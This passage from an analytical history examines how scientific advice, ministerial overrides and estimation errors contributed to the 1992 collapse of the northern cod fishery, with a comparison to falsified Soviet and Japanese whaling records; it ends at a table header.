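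## Northern cod quotas and scientific advice, 1977 to 1992

### The stock that Canada took over

In 1968 fleets landed about 810,000 tonnes of northern cod, more than three times the yearly average for the century before 1950. Canadian boats took only about 120,000 tonnes. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, list twelve foreign fleets that took the rest, and those of Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union landed about half of the total. Catches then fell until 1978, when they were 139,000 tonnes. The small-boat fishermen of Newfoundland and Labrador suffered first, because they depended on cod swimming in to the coast each summer. In 1974 they caught 35,000 tonnes.

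ICNAF's catch limits were too high to stop the decline. Fleets could not fill them even at a fishing mortality (F) of nearly 1.0, which removes close to 60% of the harvestable fish in a year. The limits became much tighter after Canada took control in 1977. Scientists calculated each year's catch at F = 0.16, 80% of the F0.1 rate, to let the spawning stock grow to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they believed it had reached that range, and they advised fishing at F0.1 from 1984.

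Officials expected this policy to allow large catches. *Toward a Policy for the Utilization of Northern Cod*, a 1979 discussion paper from the Department of Fisheries and Oceans, forecast that the stock would support a TAC of at least 350,000 tonnes by 1985. It also warned that Canada's own fleets had depleted other stocks and could do so again. Three years later, a federal task force under Michael Kirby projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The TAC never rose above 266,000 tonnes.

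### Advice, TACs and catches side by side

The TACs and most of the catches below come from Emery, whose table skips 1977, 1979 and 1981. For 1979, the department's discussion paper gives enough to work out rough figures for Canada's share. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Baird, Bishop and colleagues, 1992) gives the 1991 catch, and *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Bishop, Murphy and colleagues, 1993) gives the 1992 catch. The advice for 1990 comes from an outside panel chaired by Harris, who set it out in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (1990). The catches include fish taken by foreign trawlers beyond the 200-mile line.

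| Year | Advice (thousand tonnes, or rate of fishing) | TAC (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | F0.1 | – | – |
| 1978 | F = 0.16 | 135 | 138 |
| 1979 | F = 0.16 | About 150 for Canada | 130–140 expected for Canada |
| 1980 | F = 0.16 | 180 | 176 |
| 1981 | F = 0.16 | – | – |
| 1982 | F = 0.16 | 230 | 230 |
| 1983 | F = 0.16 | 260 | 232 |
| 1984 | F0.1 | 266 | 232 |
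| 1985 | F0.1 | 266 | 231 |
| 1986 | F0.1 | 266 | 251 |
| 1987 | F0.1 | 256 | 235 |
| 1988 | F0.1: 266 or about 290 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | F0.1: 125 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | Outside panel: F of 0.30 or less | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 100, 150 or 170, with "no need" for 100 | 190 | 171 |
| 1992 | January: a reduced catch; mid-year: the lowest possible | 185, then 120, closed in July | 44 |

It is fair to say that ministers ignored scientists' warnings about northern cod in 1989 and 1990, and partly true for 1991. People often say the same of the whole period up to the cod's collapse, but that is a poor description of the other years.

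Ministers appear to have followed the scientific advice until 1988. Baird and colleagues describe F = 0.16 and then F0.1 as the strategy in use, and Harris, who also criticised the department, blames the heavy fishing of the period on "faulty advice". For most of these years Baird and colleagues give the rule behind the advice but not the tonnage, so their account would not reveal a small excess in a single year. The clearest case is the 1988 quota of 266,000 tonnes. The scientists had calculated an F0.1 catch of either 266,000 or about 290,000 tonnes (Baird and colleagues give both figures), so the minister allowed no more than they advised. The fleets still fished at about twice the intended rate because the scientists had badly overestimated the stock.

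Warnings in those years came from outside the official advice. A few scientists inside DFO objected in 1986, and inshore fishermen had been complaining for some time. The published catches gave them some support. From 1983 to 1987 the fleets caught 15,000 to 35,000 tonnes less than the TAC each year. Between 1982 and 1986 the inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes to 72,000, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000.

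### The advice of 1989

In the autumn of 1988 DFO's scientists realised that their estimates had been too high. They were confident of it early in 1989, after adding the latest survey and catch data. The F0.1 catch for 1989 was 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's TAC.

This was alarming news for the industry, but the scientists were not predicting a collapse. They thought the stock had grown more slowly than they had previously believed and had held its size in recent years. A minister who read the advice in January 1989 would have learned that there were far fewer cod than expected and that the fleets were taking too large a share of them, but would have found nothing to suggest that the fishery would close three and a half years later.

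On 8 February the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set a provisional TAC of 235,000 tonnes, a cut of 12% rather than the 53% the rule required. The announcement said the aim was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". The second aim had some scientific basis, since Baird and colleagues, who carried out the assessments, say that a catch of 235,000 tonnes would have left the stock about as large at the start of 1990 as a year earlier.

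Siddon had therefore changed the aim from rebuilding the stock to holding it steady. Choosing the aim is a manager's job, as Gulland and Boerema had argued in 1973. His decision still overrode the scientific advice, which was based on F0.1, the government's own declared policy. The new aim also left no margin for error. The fleets took 253,000 tonnes that year, 18,000 more than the TAC, because European trawlers were fishing just outside the 200-mile line. NAFO had banned cod fishing there since 1986, but the European Community did not accept the ban.

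DFO's scientists later saw the decision as a turning point. Lilly, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, write that managers suspended the fixed rate of fishing and lowered quotas more gradually, hoping to spare the industry undue hardship, and that fishing mortality then escalated. They cite simulations by Shelton in which this change turned what might have been a severe decline into a collapse. The simulations are weaker evidence if cold water, hunger or seals killed many of the cod around 1991, because a lower quota would then have saved fewer. Lilly and colleagues note that most published studies attribute the collapse mainly or entirely to fishing, but they regard the dispute as open.

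### The Harris review

Four days after announcing the TAC, the government appointed a seven-member panel, led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University of Newfoundland, to find out how the estimates had gone so wrong. Its other members included a British government fisheries scientist, an oceanographer and a director of the inshore fishermen's union. The panel checked DFO's figures against models that other countries used, partly on computers at the British fisheries laboratory in Lowestoft. It also heard 78 presentations at public hearings, most of which reflected inshore fishermen's anger. Harris records that the fishermen kept saying "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen".

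The panel found that the fishing mortality rate, F, was 0.45 or higher. It had been at least double the intended rate since 1977, and the stock had grown until about 1984 only because many young fish had joined it. Fewer were now joining. The panel compared the number of young cod with the size of the spawning stock that had produced them to estimate the effects of different fishing rates. At an F of 0.5 or more, the spawning stock would probably shrink until it produced few young. Between 0.3 and 0.4 it would stay roughly level, and at lower rates it would grow. The panel urged cutting F to 0.30 or below immediately and to 0.20 as soon as possible.

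Harris mostly blamed the scientists for the errors. He thought they had been too sure of predictions based on short, unreliable runs of data, and so convinced that the F0.1 policy was working that they paid too little attention to the fishermen's doubts. He admitted that this was hindsight and that counting fish over so large an area is very hard. His own panel did not foresee the collapse either. In February 1990 it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, although it warned that catches at the recent level would cause a serious decline.

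The panel gave its advice as a fishing mortality rate (F), which can be roughly converted to tonnes. If an F of 0.45 produced the 1989 catch of 253,000 tonnes, then on a stock of the same size an F of 0.30 would produce about 180,000 tonnes and an F of 0.20 about 126,000. DFO's scientists had advised almost exactly 126,000 tonnes a year earlier. The TAC for 1990 was 199,262 tonnes, about 10% above the 180,000 tonnes implied by the panel's first step.

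The minister published the report on 30 March 1990 and accepted most of its 29 recommendations, but he refused a further cut to that year's TAC because of "the additional hardships it would produce in 1990", according to Emery. The government pointed out that the TAC was already 25% lower than in 1988 and said that future limits would depend on the science, consultation with the industry, and the social and economic effects. It also turned down a joint management board with Newfoundland and a unilateral claim to manage the cod beyond 200 miles. A second task force then spent the summer consulting fishermen, processors and local politicians on how to carry out the accepted recommendations.

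Canadian and foreign fleets caught 219,000 tonnes in 1990, close to 40,000 tonnes more than the panel's first step would have allowed. About half of the excess came from catches above the TAC.

### The 1991 quota

Hutchings and colleagues use the committees' own documents to trace the number for 1991 from one committee to the next.

CAFSAC, the committee of DFO scientists, listed three options. A catch of 100,000 tonnes would meet the F0.1 target. A catch of 150,000 tonnes would follow DFO's "50 percent rule", which set the new TAC halfway between the F0.1 catch and the current TAC. A catch of 170,000 tonnes would mean an F of 0.40, twice the target rate. CAFSAC added that fishing did not need to come down to F0.1 in 1991.

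Because of that sentence, the industry and government members of the Atlantic Groundfish Advisory Committee did not consider 100,000 tonnes. They debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, the last of which would have left the TAC unchanged. They had little information about how likely the stock was to grow under each option or how risky each was. The minister set the TAC at 190,000 tonnes.

The final TAC was 190,000 tonnes, 90,000 above the F0.1 catch of 100,000. The scientists accepted the first 50,000 tonnes of the difference when they advised that reaching the F0.1 target could wait. They left others to choose between 150,000 and 170,000. Only the last 20,000 tonnes overrode their advice, by exceeding every option they had listed. The industry and government committee made this easier by adding an option of 200,000 tonnes, which put the minister's figure within the range it had debated.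 The figure was also a small cut from the year before.

CAFSAC's list of catch options was already lenient by the standard of the Harris review, which had called for cutting fishing mortality (F) to 0.30 as an urgent first step. By the scientists' own estimates, that would have meant a catch of roughly 140,000 tonnes, and the only option low enough was the one they called unnecessary. The TAC of 190,000 tonnes implied an F of about 0.46, the same level the Harris panel had found.

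It is less certain why CAFSAC thought the target could wait. The most likely scientific reason is that the cod hatched in 1986 and 1987 looked numerous in the surveys, and Lilly and colleagues recall that much hope rested on them in the early 1990s. A gradual cut also suited an industry that could not adjust immediately, and the whaling scientists had reasoned the same way in 1954. The options alone do not show whether CAFSAC was honestly optimistic or had softened its advice.

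From 1989 to 1991, ministers cut the TAC more slowly than the 50 percent rule would have, even though the rule was a compromise that already made allowance for the industry and was designed for gradual cuts. For 1989 the rule would have given a TAC of about 195,000 tonnes, and the minister set 235,000. For 1990 it would have given 180,000, if the F0.1 catch was still 125,000, and the minister set 199,000. For 1991 it would have given 150,000, and the minister set 190,000.

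The 1991 override made little difference to the catch. In their 1992 assessment, Baird and colleagues put the Canadian catch at about 120,000 tonnes and the foreign catch outside the line at 48,900. Inshore fishermen caught 58,000 tonnes less than their allowance, and the offshore fleet caught 10,000 less than its own. A TAC of 150,000 tonnes would still have exceeded the Canadian catch, though if the fleets had kept the same shares, the trawlers would have had to catch about 5,000 tonnes less. Of the figures on either list, only the 100,000 tonnes that the scientists had dismissed would have reduced the Canadian catch by much.

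### The closure

In the spring of 1991 the scientists were still fairly hopeful. They estimated that cod aged three and over weighed more than a million tonnes in total. The autumn 1990 survey had found far fewer cod off southern Labrador, but its results further south were among the highest on record, and the scientists concluded that the fish had moved. By the end of 1991 this was hard to believe. The inshore catch had fallen by almost half, to 60,000 tonnes, and the autumn survey had found about half as much cod as the year before.

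In December 1991 the TAC for 1992 was 185,000 tonnes. CAFSAC reviewed the new survey in January and recommended a lower catch. On 24 February the minister cut the TAC to 120,000 tonnes, which in effect ended the trawlers' season and affected as many as 8,000 jobs. He left the traditional inshore fishery without a catch limit. The trawlers were finding few fish anyway. By mid-May Canadian boats had landed 14,400 tonnes, compared with 41,700 in the same months of 1991.

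Canada then took the unusual step of asking NAFO's scientists to check its figures, so that the European fleets would accept that the stock was in danger. Scientists from the European Community, Russia, the United States, Japan, Cuba and Denmark took part in the early June meeting. They agreed that the stock had declined rapidly and was at or near the lowest level ever observed, and they advised treating 50,000 tonnes as the F0.1 catch. CAFSAC's range was 50,000 to 79,000 tonnes. The fleets were on course to catch about 35,000 tonnes by mid-year, so CAFSAC recommended keeping the 1992 catch as low as possible.

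On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister closed the northern cod fishery for two years. This time he acted on the scientific advice within weeks. The spawning stock was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier. Bishop and colleagues put the total catch for 1992 at about 44,000 tonnes, including 14,300 tonnes that foreign boats took outside Canada's 200-mile limit.

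The year before the closure, the fishery had supported some 31,000 jobs, including those of people who supplied or served the industry, and had been worth over $700 million to the Canadian economy. Nine-tenths of the jobs were in Newfoundland and Labrador. The often repeated figure of 30,000 lost jobs is close to this estimate. About 19,000 fishermen and plant workers qualified for emergency payments of $225 to $406 a week, depending on their past unemployment benefits. People over 50 could retire early, boat owners could give up their licences for money, and others could train for different work, beginning with reading and writing if they needed it. The planned two-year closure proved far too short. In 2001 Lilly and colleagues still found the stock at an extremely low level, with no evidence of a recovery if the inshore and offshore cod were one population.

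### The ministers' reasons

The ministers defended the higher quotas mainly by pointing to jobs. Most of the coastal communities that had grown up around northern cod had almost no other source of income. A TAC of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 would have halved the allowed catch within a year and closed fish plants there. The scientists who recommended this cut had just admitted that their previous estimates were far too high, so a minister could reasonably wonder whether the new ones would also be revised. Neither the scientists nor Harris warned that the stock might collapse.

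This defence is weak because the jobs depended on the cod. If the F0.1 catch for 1990 was still about 125,000 tonnes, the three TACs from 1989 to 1991 exceeded the F0.1 catches by about 275,000 tonnes in total, little more than two years of fishing at the level the scientists advised in 1989. Nobody can be sure that a smaller catch would have kept the fishery open, since the causes of the final decline are disputed. But the ministers accepted a risk to the whole fishery for a fairly small amount of extra fish.

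The government could also protect people's incomes by paying them while the boats caught less, and it was already doing this on a small scale. In late 1989 it set aside $130 million for workers and communities that had lost their fish plants. In May 1990, less than six weeks after the minister refused to lower the TAC again, it announced a five-year, $584 million programme, part of which was for older workers who lost their jobs because of lower quotas.

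## What later reconstructions show about the stocks and the advice

The ministers who set the cod quotas from 1977 to 1988 mostly followed scientific advice, but the catches it recommended were too high. No one could have detected this error from the quotas alone. It was found later because scientists can estimate a past stock much better than a present one.

### How scientists re-estimate a past stock

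Scientists use virtual population analysis to reconstruct the size of a brood of fish. They start with the number still alive and add back, year by year, the fish that were caught and those that died of other causes. Suppose that fleets catch 30 million, 30 million and then 20 million fish from one brood over three years, that 10 million remain at the end, and that natural causes kill fish at a rate of 0.20 a year. Working backwards gives 34 million fish at the start of the third year, 75 million at the start of the second and 125 million at the start of the first.

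If the scientists wrongly believe that 40 million fish remain, their sums give 71 million for one year ago, 120 million for two years ago and 180 million for three years ago. The estimate is four times too high for the present, about twice too high for a year ago, and 1.4 times too high for three years ago. The proportional error is smaller for earlier years because the known catches make up more of the total. A minister setting next year's quota needs the estimate for the present, which is the least reliable.

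Later reconstructions also have weaknesses. They leave out fish that crews threw back dead or landed in secret, so they underestimate the number of young fish. Scientists also usually assume that natural causes kill the same share of the fish every year. If cold or hunger killed more than usual, the reconstruction underestimates the stock and makes fishing look heavier than it was.

### How wrong the cod advice was

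DFO's scientific committee, CAFSAC, found much of the error itself in November 1986. Hutchings and colleagues report that it concluded assessments since 1977 had overestimated the stock. On the revised figures, the catches that met the F0.1 target were 30% to 70% lower than the scientists had advised, and the fleets had been fishing at about twice the intended rate. A reduction of that size would have lowered the 1985 TAC from 266,000 tonnes to between 80,000 and 186,000 tonnes. The fleets caught 231,000 tonnes that year.

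The committee did not apply this to its view of the current stock. It admitted that the research survey indicated a decline since 1983 while the trawlers' catch rate indicated an increase. But it called this degree of uncertainty "not unusual" for cod and repeated the earlier finding that the stock had grown since 1977.

Then the autumn 1986 survey found an extraordinary number of cod, which brought the survey into line with the catch rate. Hutchings and colleagues argue that a stock could not have grown so much in one year and that DFO's scientists should have distrusted the result, but the scientists used it in the 1987 assessment. Independent scientists who reviewed the assessments that year found that the data fitted estimates of fishing mortality that differed by a factor of two, so a reader could still have defended either the higher or the lower estimates of the stock. DFO's scientists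 accepted the lower stock estimates only in the winter of 1988–89.

By a rough estimate, mistaken advice accounts for nearly three times as much excess catch as the period of overrides. From 1982 to 1988 the fleets caught 1.68 million tonnes. If they were fishing at twice the target rate, about half of that, 840,000 tonnes, was above the F0.1 catch. From 1989 to 1991, when ministers set catches above the advice, the fleets caught 643,000 tonnes. The F0.1 catches for those years came to about 350,000 tonnes, so the excess was about 290,000.

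The comparison is a little unfair to the scientists, because the later catches came from a smaller stock and each tonne probably did more damage. It may also be too generous to them, because the F0.1 catches for 1989 to 1991 are based on estimates that could themselves have been too high. "Mistaken" is a less apt word for the advice after November 1986, because the committee then had the correction in its own documents.

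### Why trawler catch rates can stay high while fish disappear

Trawler crews sought out dense groups of cod, so they spent most of their recorded hours on good fishing grounds. A shrinking stock can also gather into fewer groups that are nearly as dense as before. When this happens, the catch per hour falls more slowly than the number of fish.

Suppose the catch rate varies with the square root of abundance, and a stock falls from 1,000,000 tonnes to 250,000. Only a quarter of the fish remain, but the catch rate falls only to half its earlier level, because the square root of a quarter is a half. Scientists who assume that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will conclude that 500,000 tonnes are left, and the F0.1 catch they calculate will be twice what it should be.

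Murphy and Shelton (1997) explain in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* that the simplest index, the year's total catch divided by total effort, is suitable when differences between vessels, gear, areas and seasons have no significant effect. When these differences matter, scientists can use a statistical model to separate the effect of a larger boat, for example, from the effect of more fish. Such a model can't easily detect an improvement that reaches every boat at once, such as better electronics, because it raises catch rates just as a growing stock would.

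Fishermen on the coast, who used traps and gillnets that stay in one place, saw something quite different from the trawler crews. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that these fishermen reported catch rates falling by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Over the same years they had moved to larger traps and smaller meshes and were leaving their gear in the water for longer, which should have raised the catch. The number of cod reaching the coast may therefore have fallen by even more. Coastal catch rates don't measure the whole stock, though, because they could also have fallen if more cod stayed offshore.

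Although many accounts blame misleading catch rates for the fishery's collapse, Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, found no evidence that assuming catch rates were proportional to stock size was a significant factor. Shelton tried other relationships between catch rate and stock size, then re-estimated the stock's history from research surveys alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years.

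Shelton had worked on DFO's cod assessments, so the finding is partly a department scientist clearing the department's method. The 1986 survey still supports the conclusion, because even an assessment that ignored the trawlers would have included the survey's freak result. The finding also fits Shelton's earlier simulations, in which the slow quota cuts after 1989 turned a severe decline into a collapse. If both are right, bad estimates caused much of the decline and overriding the scientific advice caused the rest.

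### Overfishing, cold water or movement

By 1993 six Canadian cod stocks had fallen so low that the government closed them to fishing. One proposed explanation was that too few young cod had joined the stocks. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, compared earlier broods with those that should have supplied most of the spawners at the time of the collapse. They could not detect a difference in size, and calculated that they would almost certainly have noticed an overall drop of 20%.

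They also looked into why others had seen a shortage of young fish. Reconstructions from the catches showed a decline from the early 1980s, but the research surveys showed none. If crews threw small cod overboard, that would explain the gap, because the discarded fish are missing from the catch records. If this was happening, young cod should have died faster where fishing for adults was heavier, and they did in all six stocks. This is consistent with discarding but doesn't prove it, because harsher sea conditions that killed both young and old cod could leave a similar pattern.

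Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, extended the comparison to 20 stocks. They again found that very high fishing mortality, but not poor survival of young fish, preceded the stocks' lowest points. Cod could also still produce many offspring each when their numbers were low. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, reviewed the research and named excessive fishing as the "sole significant cause" of the northern cod's collapse.

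These three works share authors, so they are not independent findings. Some support comes from research on a neighbouring stock, the cod of the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. In 1995 the scientists who assessed that stock examined why so many fish hatched between 1985 and 1987 had died early. According to Hutchings and colleagues, those scientists judged that heavier fishing was the most likely cause and that seals and the environment were unlikely to have been the main one.

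DFO officials and their defenders pointed instead to natural causes. *The Collapse of the Northern Cod Fishery* lists sudden changes in water temperature on the spawning grounds among those they suggested. The department's 1995 report on Newfoundland's bottom-living fish gave about half of its overview to environmental explanations and hardly mentioned fishing. The department had set the quotas, so it had an obvious interest in blaming cold water, but the idea had real evidence behind it. Northern shrimp and Arctic cod, which like colder water, spread south in those years. Cod also declined across much of the Northwest Atlantic at about the same time, which a common environmental cause could explain. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these stocks were also being heavily fished.

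Movement can't explain the disappearance of a whole stock, because fish that had only moved should have turned up again, and scientists were still finding very few in 2001. But cod may well have shifted south and crowded together, which would explain the good survey results there in 1990 and why trawlers kept finding fish.

Overfishing and cold could have worked together, since a stock that has already been fished down has fewer fish to lose in a bad year. The dispute mainly concerns the years around 1991. CAFSAC had concluded by 1986, well before the final decline, that the fleets were taking twice the intended share. So even if cold water fully explained that decline, the advice of the early 1980s would still have been wrong. The cold-water explanation would do much more to justify the decisions ministers made from 1989 to 1991.

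### The two-year recovery

When the minister closed the fishery in July 1992, the department's press release included a graph of the projected recovery. It showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes, a size last seen in 1972. The two-year closure and the two years of income support for people who had lost their work were apparently based on this graph.

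Hutchings and colleagues concluded that the department had probably made its projection by multiplying the estimated number of cod of each age in 1992 by the average weight at that age, and assuming that for two years cod would die only of natural causes, at a rate of 0.20. The projection implied that the spawning stock would grow at a rate, r, of 0.80 to 1.10 a year, enough to more than double it every year at the low end and triple it at the high end. Published estimates for northern cod, including one by Hutchings and Myers in 1994, ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, or 9% to 19% a year. Of 20 North Atlantic cod stocks, only three had predicted rates above 0.80, and cod in those stocks mature at two or three years of age, while northern cod mature at six or seven.

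The spawning stock in 1992 was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. It would need 10 years to reach 600,000 tonnes if it started at 110,000 and grew at a rate of 0.17, but nearly 24 years if it started at 72,000 and grew at 0.09.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the department, because the published rates describe long-run growth. A stock can grow faster for a year or two if many young fish are about to mature, and the broods of 1986 and 1987 had looked large. But the projection then depended entirely on those fish being there, and the department treated its count of them as exact. The "high" and "low" lines on the graph came from two different methods of calculation, each of which treated its starting numbers as certain, so they were not the margin of error a reader would naturally take them for.

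Even the cautious growth rates were too optimistic. At those rates, the stock would have at least doubled in the nine years to 2001, but scientists found no clear sign of recovery. Cod evidently kept dying faster than assumed in the published estimates, which gives some support to the view that fishing was only part of the problem.

### What the Soviet fleets really caught

The whale reconstructions had to start by correcting the catch records, because the Soviet Union had submitted false figures since 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compare reported and actual catches using the fleets' own secret reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. Worldwide, Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report nearly 180,000 of them. Most of the difference was in the Antarctic. The Antarctic figures for 1946 to 1986 are as follows, with totals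 that include a few other species.

| Species | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets had state production targets to meet, and planners often raised a target to whatever a fleet had achieved the year before. The treaty's system of national inspectors did not stop illegal catches. In 1966 inspectors with the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales it took were caught in breach of the rules, and noted that the ship would not have met its target with legal whales alone. Two years later inspectors on the same ship tried to stop the killing of undersized sperm whales, but Moscow urged them by telegram to work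 with the captains to fulfil the plan.

After the Cold War, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov told 1,500 marine mammal scientists the truth about Soviet whaling. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale scientist Berzin, describes this as a national confession. Scientists could then correct the record because, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016), some Soviet biologists had kept copies of the secret material.

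### Seventeen years without observers

Norway proposed in 1955 that the IWC put an observer from another country on every factory ship. Observers started work in 1972.

Some of the delay was legal, because the 1946 treaty didn't allow for international inspection. Governments had to negotiate a protocol, which came into force in 1959. After that, the Soviet delegation repeatedly gave reasons to wait. It refused to discuss the observer plan while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the IWC. When they were returning, it wanted all five governments to ratify their agreement on catch shares first. The Soviet commissioner also wanted only observers from communist countries on Soviet ships. The members agreed on draft rules in 1963, but the Soviet Union then asked for a new division of the catch before it would apply them, and Japan refused to discuss shares until the rules were in place. The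 agreement expired in 1966 without any observer having gone to sea.

A secret report from 1961 quoted an estimate that 60% of the whales taken by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were killed in breach of the regulations, and that the fleets would have to give up this part of their catch if observers came aboard.

When the scheme finally began, Japanese observers sailed with the Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with the Japanese. This was a poor choice, as the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. The large-scale cheating did stop, but *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) found that illegal catches continued, and Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that at least 17 blue whales were killed illegally in the first year. A crew that had killed a protected whale would radio ahead, and the factory ship's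 crew would keep the observer busy for the half-hour it took to cut up the carcass. *What's the catch?* (2015), a study of Japanese sperm whale records, also points out that one observer couldn't be on deck day and night.

Japan, like the Soviet Union, falsified its whaling data. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, used the corrected Soviet records to check what Japan had reported for southern sperm whales. Before 1972 one Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, and only 153 of them reached the legal minimum length of 11.6 metres. Japanese fleets reported killing 5,799 females and claimed that 5,686 of them met the minimum, nearly all by less than half a metre.

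### What the false reports did to the science

Unreported catches lead scientists to underestimate how large a stock originally was. If the catch rate falls by a tenth after whalers report killing 25,000 whales, scientists will estimate that the stock began at 250,000. If the whalers actually killed 50,000, the stock began at 500,000 and has lost twice as many whales as the scientists think.

The humpback whale suffered most. In March 1958 the IWC's scientists suggested an annual catch of about 1,250 humpbacks for the whole Antarctic. In February and March that year, the Soviet factory ship *Slava* and its catchers killed 1,500 in less than a month. Over the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets took about 25,000, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales. The IWC gave humpbacks full protection in the southern hemisphere in 1963, but Soviet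 whalers killed another 4,489 in the 1964/65 season. The commissioners could have followed their scientists' advice exactly and still not saved these whales, so the losses can't be blamed on advice that was overridden, mistaken or softened.

The false reports led the IWC to make a harmful decision about North Pacific sperm whales. Soviet crews were killing large numbers of small females and reporting them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that they would take more females. But it was the females that were already badly depleted.

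The corrected figures also show that whales benefited little when the IWC at last set roughly the right limit. In 1968/69 its limit of 3,200 units was within the scientists' estimate of the sustainable yield, and governments reported a catch of 2,469. But the Soviet fleets, whose share was under 1,000 units, actually took 2,674. Adding what other countries reported brings the total to more than 4,100 units, well above the sustainable yield.

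Many people suspected that something was wrong with the Soviet figures. The members of the Committee of Three saw that catch per unit of effort and the average length of the whales were falling steadily in other countries' data, while the Soviet figures were, in Holt's phrase, "all over the place". A Soviet fleet captain, Alexey Solyanik, advised Holt not to waste too much time on them. The committee left most of the Soviet catch and effort data out of its analysis. Its final report still showed a sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia, but the IWC merely "took note". Ivashchenko and Clapham see large illegal catches as the only plausible explanation for the rise. Norwegian whalers had discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960 but kept it out of the IWC because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from any agreement.

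### How the whale forecasts fared

The Committee of Three's main estimate, that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, held up fairly well despite the false Soviet catch reports. The committee had set most of the Soviet data aside, and fin whales were one of the few species whose catches the Soviet fleets over-reported.

Its warning that larger catches would run the stock down was also right about the direction. The fin whale catch fell from 18,668 in 1962/63 to 13,870 and then 7,308 over the next two seasons. Some of this fall came from a switch to sei whales. The fleets took 8,286 of them in 1963/64, according to channel6.dk's *Whaling statistics*, and more than twice as many a year later. But estimates of the sustainable fin whale catch fell too, as they should when whalers keep taking more than the yield. They fell to 4,500 in 1966 and, in the view of most of the IWC's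 scientists, to at most 3,300 in 1969.

The level was probably too high. Holt, looking back, calls the advice, including the committee's, "highly over-optimistic" because whalers had depleted the blue, fin and sei whales much further than anyone imagined. One likely reason for the overestimate is the ear-plug error, which halved the whales' apparent ages. Scientists discovered it only in the mid-1960s, after the committee had reported. Animals that live twice as long die and replace themselves about half as fast, so a yield calculated from the mistaken ages alone would be about double the true one.

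In 1989 the IWC's scientists estimated that there were between 2,096 and 4,000 fin whales in the southern hemisphere, far below the earlier figure of about 100,000, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Grim Report Notes Severely Depleted Whale Populations*. The 1989 estimate was almost certainly too low, because the survey ships worked near the ice and many fin whales feed further north.

If the error over age doubled the committee's estimate of the sustainable catch, the true figure in 1963 was 2,500 fin whales, and following the advice would have meant killing 2,500 too many the next season. The commissioners' limit of 10,000 units let the fleets kill another 8,870. On that assumption, overriding the advice did over three times as much harm to fin whales that season as the likely error in it. For northern cod, however, the faulty advice caused most of the damage.

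## What insiders say happened to the advice before the decision

For about ten years, scientists recommended cod catches that were too high, and whaling scientists in the 1950s asked for smaller cuts than they thought necessary. Catch and quota records don't show why. Interviews, internal memoranda and recollections can help, but nearly everyone who left them had a reputation, a job or a cause to protect, and most gave their accounts after they knew how badly things had turned out. A paper written at the time by someone with little to gain from it is better evidence, and one exists for northern cod.

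### The warnings of 1986

By 1986 Newfoundland's inshore fishermen were blaming their poor catches on the trawlers, which they said took the cod before it could reach the coast. DFO's scientists had blamed cold water. In October, DFO staff in St. John's met to discuss the disagreement and sent a list of questions to CAFSAC, the department's scientific committee. CAFSAC considered them on 14 November.

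George Winters, who headed the department's Newfoundland division for pelagic fish, shellfish and marine mammals, wrote one of the papers at that meeting and gave it a mock-Latin title that means roughly "not worth a rat's arse". The trawlers' catch rate and the research survey disagreed, so the cod assessors had assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between. Winters objected that they had no reason to pick the middle. One indicator might be wrong, in which case they should have dropped it, or both might be wrong in the same direction.

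Winters concluded that DFO had overestimated the stock since 1977, mainly because it relied too heavily on trawler catch rates. He also tested the cold-water explanation for the poor inshore catches, and found a statistically significant link between lower inshore catches and trawlers taking a larger share of the stock. He blamed the inshore failures on overfishing caused by "persistently inappropriate advice on TAC levels". This is strong evidence because Winters was criticising his own department, in an unpublished paper, years before the collapse.

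The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association had meanwhile hired three biologists at Memorial University, led by Keats, to review DFO's figures. The association wanted the trawlers to catch less, and the biologists had only four weeks. But they used DFO's own estimates, and their simplest exercise was to track how each estimate changed over the years. *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (Finlayson, 1991) reproduces the numbers.

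| Year | First estimate of the stock (thousand tonnes) | Estimate for the same year, made in 1986 (thousand tonnes) |
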